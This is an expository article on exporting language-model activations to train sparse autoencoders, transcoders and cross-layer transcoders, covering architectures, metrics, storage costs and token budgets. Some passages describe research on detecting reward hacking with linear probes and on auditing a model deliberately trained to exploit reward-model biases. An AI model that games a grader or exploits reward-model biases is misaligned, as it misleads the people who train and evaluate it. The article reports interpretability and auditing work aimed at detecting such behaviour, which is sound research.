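# Bulk Activation Export for Training Sparse Autoencoders and Transcoders

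## What sparse dictionaries are and why they train on activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates one step of the larger model's computation. Both are called dictionaries because each holds a long list of learned units and describes the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Training a dictionary takes millions to billions of activation vectors that only the language model can produce, and with the largest models, getting those vectors to the person training the dictionary is hard.

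### Inside the language model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the computation of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network with one hidden layer) then processes each token by itself. Each block adds its output to the vector it received:

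$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks added.

An activation is the vector for one token at one point in this process, and its width is the number of values it holds. A site is one layer and one position within that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 values wide. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at each of these layers on the residual stream after the MLP block, the attention output, the MLP output, and the step from MLP input to MLP output.

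A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself, and individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is the starting point of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). On this view, the model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and it fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at each token, it should be possible to recover the directions from enough examples. The hypothesis has known counterexamples, and He and colleagues treat it more as a useful framework than as a settled fact.

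### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder maps an activation $x$ of width $d$ to a much longer list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the $M$ entries of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. $M$ is the dictionary size. (Many papers call latents "features".) Training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the form that Templeton and colleagues used:

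$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with the total activity of the latents. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$, the length of the latent's decoder column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to match.

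Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with dictionary sizes of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One latent in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries of $f(x)$ and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty term. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a threshold that it learns for each latent. Google's researchers chose JumpReLU for most of the dictionaries that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released for the Gemma 3 family of open models, and they penalised the count of active latents directly. The choice makes no difference to the training data. Any single-site SAE needs one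 activation per token from its site, and its loss involves neither the text nor the model's eventual answer. (The text comes back in later, when someone wants to know what a latent responds to and looks up the passages where it was most active.)

### Transcoders and dictionaries that span layers

An SAE describes what is present at a site but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP block and another latent just after it. By intervening on one input, a researcher can show that the first latent helps to activate the second on that input. This does not show that it does so in general, because the MLP block is nonlinear and the connection between the latents changes with the input.

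A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP block. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but the input is the vector entering the MLP block and the target is the vector leaving it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\lVert f(x) \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' activity. The direct influence of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is then the earlier latent's activity on this input multiplied by a number that depends only on the trained weights and so is the same for all inputs. Transcoder latents seem no harder to interpret than SAE latents. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 latents of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of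 the SAE's, a difference too small to rank the two.

A transcoder is trained on pairs of activations, the MLP block's input and output for each token. Transformers rescale the residual stream before it enters the block, and the transcoders in Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) all take their input after that rescaling. Anyone requesting recordings from someone else has to specify whether they want the input from before or after rescaling.

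Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output and called the result a skip transcoder:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

An MLP block behaves in part like a linear map. The skip path can carry that part, which leaves the latents free for the rest. A skip transcoder trains on the same pairs as an ordinary transcoder, and the loss is again the squared error against the MLP output, with TopK in place of a sparsity penalty. On Gemma 2 2B, replacing the MLP block with the skip transcoder raised the model's prediction error by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE on the MLP output. The skip transcoder's latents also scored higher on automated interpretability tests.

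Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so SAEs at separate layers tend to learn the same concept several times over. The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, has a single set of latents for several layers at once. For activations $a^l$ at each layer $l$ in a chosen set:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

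$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat{a}^l \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

A crosscoder needs each token's activations from all its layers kept together. It can cover just some of a model's layers. McDougall and colleagues trained theirs on four, placed 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. Their crosscoders are also "weakly causal", meaning each latent takes its input from one layer and helps to reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

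The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to transcoders. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With $x^l$ for the input at layer $l$ and $y^l$ for the MLP output there:

$$f^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\,f^k$$

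The loss is the sum of the squared errors $\lVert y^l - \hat{y}^l \rVert^2$ over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty on every latent. CLTs are appealing because one can replace all of a model's MLP blocks at once. When Ameisen and colleagues did this to an 18-layer model, the altered model's top next-token choice matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. But training a CLT requires activations from every layer, as Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs.

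| Dictionary | What it needs for each token | Vectors per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation at one site | 1 |
| Transcoder | The input and output of one MLP block | 2 |
| Skip transcoder | The input and output of one MLP block | 2 |
| Crosscoder over $k$ sites | The activation at each of the $k$ sites | $k$ |
| CLT over $L$ layers | The input and output of every MLP block | $2L$ |

For a model with 32 layers, a CLT therefore takes 64 vectors per token where an SAE takes one.

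### Two measures of a dictionary

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, where a latent is active if its entry in $f(x)$ is nonzero. A low L0 makes the description of an activation short enough to read. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, fewer than 300 of 34 million latents were active on an average token.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation over the dataset, and averages taken over tokens:

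$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A dictionary that always returns the average activation scores 0, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1. For a transcoder, the MLP output replaces $x$. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for their SAEs, and Draye and colleagues report about 70 to 80% for CLTs on two small models.

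These figures are not always comparable, because papers compute them differently. McDougall et al. measure the error against the dataset average, as above, and report the unexplained share. He et al. divide the error by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ without first subtracting the average, which gives a higher score whenever the average activation is far from zero. Suppose the squared length of an activation averages 100, of which 60 comes from the dataset average and 40 from variation around it. An error of 10 then gives 90% explained under He et al.'s formula and 75% explained (25% unexplained) under McDougall et al.'s.

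A dictionary with more active latents can reconstruct more of the activation, so there is a tradeoff between sparsity and explained variance. Better designs reduce this tradeoff. He and colleagues found that TopK lowered the number of active latents from around 150 to 50 with explained variance as good or better. Explained variance also doesn't measure whether the missing part mattered to the model. When McDougall and colleagues put reconstructions back into the running model, SAEs on the residual stream damaged its predictions more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs did, though the unexplained share was roughly the same. Many papers therefore also report the rise in the model's prediction error.

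### Why text alone is not enough

The language model stays frozen while a dictionary trains. Its weights turn text into activations, and a different model would turn the same text into different vectors, with different directions for the dictionary to find. Anyone starting from a collection of text therefore also needs the model's weights and the machines to run them. For an 8-billion-parameter model the hardware requirement is modest, and He and colleagues say a single A100, a data-centre GPU, is enough. Kimi K2 Thinking is also an open model, but it has a trillion parameters. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes recording activations from it, using eight GPUs for each running copy of the model.

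Outside researchers cannot access a closed model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and observe outputs without inspecting weights or activations, and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. A researcher with only this access cannot train an SAE on the model, however much text they collect from it, because SAEs train on activations.

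Activations, by contrast, can be used without the weights, but they take up far more space than text. He and colleagues put text at 2 bytes per token and an activation from Llama-3.1-8B at about 8 KB (4,096 values at 2 bytes each), a factor of 4,096. Two bytes can number only 65,536 different tokens, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary is about twice that, but even at 4 bytes per token the factor would be 2,048. These figures are for one site. The 64 vectors that a CLT needs from the same model take up about half a megabyte per token. In Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 TB after compression, while the tokens themselves would fit in 6 to 12 GB.

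There are four ways to bring the activations and the training together. In a bulk export, the provider, meaning the company that holds the weights and runs the model, saves the activations to files and gives them to the researcher. Streaming feeds activations into dictionary training as the model computes them, then discards them. In a provider-side job, the provider trains the dictionary on its own machines to the researcher's specification. Researchers can also work on site at the provider. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends this, along with restricted interfaces, because outsiders who have the activations can more easily reverse-engineer the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists on-site work among physical safeguards.

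## Deciding whether a question needs a new dictionary

All four arrangements are expensive for a model with a trillion parameters, and many questions about a model's internals do not need a dictionary. A researcher can often detect one known behaviour with a linear probe, which takes a tiny fraction of the data. Newer methods also compete with dictionaries at finding things nobody specified in advance.

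### Activation volumes compared

A linear probe is a direction in activation space that separates examples with some property from examples without it. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. With $\bar{x}_+$ for the average activation over examples that have the property and $\bar{x}_-$ for the average over examples that lack it:

$$u = \bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-, \qquad \text{score}(x) = u \cdot x$$

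A high score on new text suggests that the property is present. A steering vector is often the same direction $u$. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs and observes how the output changes.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes of this kind for reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire found the direction by subtracting averages over simple synthetic code examples. The probes caught cases that a second language model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning, and they worked well beyond their training data.

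Training a probe takes little storage. Goodfire's recording from Kimi K2 Thinking took up 33 TB for 3 billion tokens, or about 11 KB per activation. At that size, 10,000 labelled examples with one activation each fill about 110 MB. Saving an activation for every token would take more space, but the researcher can average each example's activations over its tokens before saving.

Retrieval needs more data but still no training. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes a version called HARP. It stored 26 million activations per layer from about 3,900 documents, and kept the 64 tokens on either side of each activation. To interpret a new activation, a language-model agent looks up similar ones, reads their text, guesses a shared concept and averages the matching activations into a direction. It then subtracts that direction and searches again with what remains. On Kimi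 K2 Thinking, 26 million activations would fill about 290 GB.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to try to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the second is cut off at the layer the activation comes from. The researchers first fine-tuned the pair on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for descriptions that the second could turn back into the right activation. Explained variance rose from about 0.3–0.4 after fine-tuning to 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

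Most of an NLA's cost is computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing 3 billion activations just once each would require generating 1.5 trillion tokens. For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a simpler kind of activation reader on 16,000 to 3 million sequences, with one activation from each.

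Training an NLA of this design also requires the model's weights, because both halves start as copies of the model. A bulk export would therefore not let an outsider train one for a closed model.

| Method | What it needs besides activations | Activations at one site | Size at 11 KB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or steering vector | Labels for a known property | 10,000 (illustrative) | 0.11 GB |
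| Simpler activation reader | The model's weights | 16,000 to 3 million | 0.18 to 33 GB |
| Retrieval (HARP) | The text around each activation | 26 million | 290 GB |
| SAE | Nothing during training | 3 billion (Goodfire's recording) | 33 TB |

### What a dictionary adds

Training a dictionary requires no labels, so its latents can include concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a probe finds only what the researcher has labeled. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, an account of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, gives this as a main advantage over probes, along with the fact that researchers can train a dictionary once and then search it with little compute. But each dictionary is trained for one model, and providers replace their models often, so the compute saved depends partly on whether an old dictionary can be adapted to a new version.

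NLAs and retrieval also work without labels, but they don't explain how the model computes something. An NLA describes the contents of one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model is running. Transcoders can help with both.

Dictionaries also take less compute to run. An SAE's encoder is one matrix multiplication per token, so it may be practical to apply to every token of a large training run, whereas an NLA becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens of a single transcript. An NLA can also produce unsupported details, such as the name of a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. An SAE is probably less prone to this, though a person or another model still has to work out what each latent means.

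*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used circuit analysis to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model, gave the model the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and traced the last word of the second line back through the transcoder's latents. Latents for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

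Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later confirmed this with a different method. They trained an NLA at the layer where the earlier group had located the planning, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in its description of the activation at the line break. They then replaced the original activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. Haiku 3.5 consistently rhymed with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because they had not chosen the right layer for that model. Adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the activation changed Opus's rhyme only about half the time.

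### The dispute over usefulness

Much of the criticism of SAEs is that simpler methods do as well or better on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. The comparison covered conditions in which already-learned features should help: few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

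Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, it found that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than SAEs did, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a wider move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems on which they could measure progress. Nanda and colleagues advise starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only when these have failed. By that rule, training a new dictionary comes late in a project. The team did not stop training dictionaries, however. McDougall and Conmy, who co-wrote the post, also worked on Gemma Scope 2, which came out the same year.

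The tests so far concerned properties that the researchers had already named. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested discovery, where dictionaries ought to be stronger. They averaged the activations over each of several hundred short passages and asked for the five main concepts in each average. HARP's answers covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as those from trained methods, which included an SAE from Google's first Gemma Scope release. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because it was trained on activations from single tokens, not averages, and because they added legal documents to HARP's database after it did badly on summaries of bills. Their steering result is stronger evidence for HARP. A language-model judge scored HARP's steering ten times as high as a Gemma Scope SAE's, even though the concepts came from labels on that SAE's latents.

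SAEs did no better in an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues of a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model's training data included invented documents about biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's outputs during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Language-model agents had to find the root cause of this behavior. With an NLA, they could find it without seeing any training data, but SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. The choice of training text may partly explain this, since earlier work had found that SAEs trained without the invented documents do not learn a clear latent for reward-model bias. But the NLA's training text did not include the documents either. When the agents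 could search the pretraining text, which contained the documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

Anthropic, which has trained some of the largest dictionaries, has also changed its priorities. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is what dictionaries are for. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Another was the need to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. Both require work on activations, which can be done without a dictionary.

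In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) makes the more radical argument that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. Much of the argument rests on InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons made sense on their own. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them do. In a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction error by just 2.9%, according to a Goodfire result relayed by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Cammarata's essay is a self-described working hypothesis, and it is too recent to justify ruling out dictionaries.

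People who still train SAEs mostly defend them as one tool among several. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool" and present a new variant. Lin and Chanin's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces both natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and additional SAEs on Neuronpedia, which hosts both. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs have taught its researchers a great deal but produce outputs that are hard to read.

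Others object to the critics' standard. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their expected uses. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly argues that judging interpretability by practical benchmarks selects for methods that score well, whether or not they explain anything. These arguments are a fair defence of basic research, but they will not persuade a provider to export 33 TB of activations for a task that a probe does better.

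A new dictionary is therefore most justified when the question is how a model computes something, or when someone needs to track many concepts over more text than an NLA can handle. For a known property, a probe should come first. For open-ended discovery, a researcher can start with retrieval, which at HARP's scale needs less than 1% as many activations as Goodfire recorded, and request more only if retrieval falls short.

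### Studying an open model in place of a closed one

An outsider who cannot get activations from a closed model might study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to answer it from. For each prompt $x$ they computed the model's log-odds, which show how strongly it favours one answer, and then the change on removing sentence $i$:

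$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

Both need only the probabilities of the two answers, which some providers report, so the test also works on some closed models. The researchers measured agreement between two models by $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

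Across pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.72 for the log-odds but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. (Shuffled data gave 0.175, and repeated measurements at least 0.913.) So models that gave similar answers often depended on different parts of the passage. Between open and closed models, the median for sentence effects was 0.40. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median over all pairs to 0.17. However, the difference between 0.72 and 0.45 overstates the gap between answers and reasons, because among questions with the same correct answer, the $r^2$ for log-odds dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5, close to the figure for sentence effects.

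The researchers could also compare activations across the open models. Removing a sentence shifted the final activation by a similar amount in different models ($r^2$ of 0.84), but there was much less agreement in how far the shift pointed towards one answer or the other ($r^2$ of 0.20). A dictionary's latents are directions, so this low agreement suggests that they may not transfer well between models. Chlenski and colleagues did not test SAE latents directly, but they suspect that agreement would be low because SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points already differ.

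A substitute model can still be useful on some prompts. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen had 82% accuracy in identifying the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, compared with 29% for random choice and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, its accuracy was 47%.

All of this concerns questions with a fixed set of answers, but much of what people want to know about frontier models involves long, open-ended text. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not report answer probabilities to users. A dictionary trained on Kimi K2 Thinking could help a researcher develop a method or show, for example, that a large model can plan a rhyme. It would be weak evidence about how Claude plans one, and an outsider could not run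 this test on Claude to measure how weak that evidence is.

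## How many tokens a dictionary needs

Published dictionaries have trained on as few as 5 million tokens and as many as 136 billion. Goodfire ran 3 billion through Kimi K2 Thinking. The number matters to anyone requesting activations from a provider, because the provider has to run the language model on every new token and then store or send the activations.

### Published budgets

Companies studying their own models have used the most tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used 136 billion tokens for an SAE with only 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's base model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used 4 billion tokens for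 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, 8 billion for intermediate sizes, and 16 billion for dictionaries of about a million.

Dictionaries on open models in 2026 have mostly been trained on fewer tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports an SAE trained on 1 billion tokens from Qwen3.5-9B, and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports one trained on 500 million from Qwen3-8B. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the fewest of the four, 5 million, on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

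| Model | Latents | Tokens | Tokens per latent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | 1.05 million | 16 billion | 15,000 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (base) | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* |
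| Kimi K2 Thinking | not given | 3 billion | – | Goodfire |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65,536 | 1 billion | 15,000 | *Beyond Token Scale* |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 500 million | 7,600 | *Size Doesn't Matter* |
| Llama-3.2-1B (CLT) | 65,536 per layer | 300 million | 4,600 per layer | Draye and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32,768 | 5 million | 150 | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |

Dictionary size doesn't explain the differences, since the number of tokens per latent ranges from about 150 to 244,000. Model size doesn't explain them either, though there is some reason to think it should matter. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a small model, while a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to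 reach the same reconstruction error. But Goodfire reports no comparison with a smaller recording, so its figure of 3 billion tokens is a judgement rather than a measured minimum.

A small number of tokens can be enough to compare dictionary designs. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, used 10 million tokens from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, to test whether a dictionary should reuse the model's own choice of experts. Their SAE explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs, against 0.387 to 0.481 for three controls. They did not test whether its latents were interpretable. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a much larger project that covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters, but its description of the training gives no token count.

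Another approach is to fix the amount of compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, and find the best balance between the two. Templeton and colleagues measured how the loss depended on both for Claude 3 Sonnet, and used the result to choose the number of steps for their SAE with 34 million latents. As compute grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so each latent got less data.

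Many of those latents were wasted. About 65% were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left only about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues had just 7% dead latents in their GPT-4 SAE, after changing how training starts and adding a loss term that makes dead latents help with the reconstruction. (The test is a little harsh on rare concepts. A perfectly good latent for something that occurs once in 10 million tokens would fail it 37% of the time.)

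### Unique activations and presentations

A token budget can refer to the number of unique activations, $U$, or to the number of presentations, $N$, which counts an activation again each time the dictionary trains on it. The number of passes over the data is $N/U$. The two are equal for the Qwen3-8B SAE, which trained once on each of 500 million tokens (244,140 steps of 2,048 activations). The Llama-3.1-70B SAE trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or 82 million presentations, so it saw each of its 5 million activations about 16 times. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trained its Llama-3.1-8B SAEs on 500 million tokens and mostly kept the versions from the second pass, after about a billion presentations.

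An export only has to contain the unique activations. Going over them again costs the researcher training time but costs the provider nothing.

Repetition can't help with a feature that never occurs in the recording, however. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, express this as a probability. If a feature occurs at each token with probability $p$, and the activations are independent samples, the chance that all $U$ of them miss it is

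$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears twice on average in a recording of 20 million activations, and there is a 13.5% chance that it doesn't appear at all. Training on the recording for 64 passes presents two examples 128 times but adds no new ones. A recording of 160 million activations contains 16 examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 9 million.

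Real text is less favourable, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose the feature represents an obscure chemical element, and each article about the element mentions it 20 times. At the same overall frequency, there is one such article per 200 million tokens, so a recording of 20 million tokens misses the feature about 90% of the time. Short passages from many documents therefore cover more features than the same number of tokens from a few long documents.

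A dictionary also needs more than one example to learn a feature. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency in text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. If each latent needs about the same number of examples, the data required should grow in proportion to the number of latents.

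Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving rose as about $M^{0.65}$, so doubling the dictionary size $M$ took only about 57% more tokens. They expect this trend to stop holding at some size because only a few latents are active on each token. If the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of latents, the number of tokens each latent can learn from shrinks towards zero. Neither result separates the effect of new activations from that of more training.

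### How far repetition can replace new activations

Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of presentations and the number of unique activations separately. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using web text from the public FineWeb dataset. The SAEs had 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 latents, with an average of 32 active per token. They used BatchTopK, a form of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. For each size, they fixed the number of presentations at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion, and varied the number of unique activations across eight values, from 1/128 of that number to all of it. They scored the resulting 96 runs by explained variance (EV) on a million tokens left out of training.

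A larger dictionary was hardly any better when there were too few unique activations. With 1 million unique activations repeated to make 128 million presentations, EV was 0.580 with 16,000 latents, 0.587 with 32,000 and 0.586 with 64,000. When all 128 million activations were unique, EV was 0.639, 0.661 and 0.665.

As the number of unique activations grew, EV rose quickly and then levelled off. For each dictionary size and training budget, the table gives the smallest number tested that came within 0.005 of the best EV. The last two columns are for the largest budget.

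| Latents | 128M presentations | 640M presentations | 1.28B presentations | Best EV | Storage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8M | 20M | 20M | 0.653 | 64× |
| 32,000 | 16M | 40M | 40M | 0.681 | 32× |
| 64,000 | 16M | 80M | 80M | 0.703 | 16× |
| 128,000 | 16M | 80M | 160M | 0.720 | 8× |

At the largest budget, all four SAE sizes reached the plateau with 1,250 unique activations per latent. The next lower number tested, 625, was too few, so the threshold is between the two. Saving 1,250 activations per latent and repeating them takes 8 to 64 times less storage than saving a new one for every presentation. For the smallest SAE, that reduces storage from 9.54 TiB to about 0.15 TiB.

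By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept just common enough to get its own latent would occur roughly a thousand times in a recording of this size, and would almost certainly occur at least once in a far smaller one. The plateau therefore probably depends more on how many different examples a latent needs than on which features are missing from the recording.

A short pilot run could lead a researcher to request too few tokens. For the SAE with 128,000 latents, the threshold rose from 16 million to 80 million and then to 160 million tokens as the training budget grew. A large SAE that has barely trained has a low best EV, which a small recording can match. The threshold might rise further with more than 1.28 billion presentations.

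EV levelled off in the same way at layers 5 and 25, in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and in SAEs using ordinary TopK or JumpReLU. With 640 million presentations, the threshold was 40 million tokens for web text and Python code but 80 million for mathematical text. All these checks used 32,000 latents, so they don't show whether the threshold grows with dictionary size in the same way for other models or other text.

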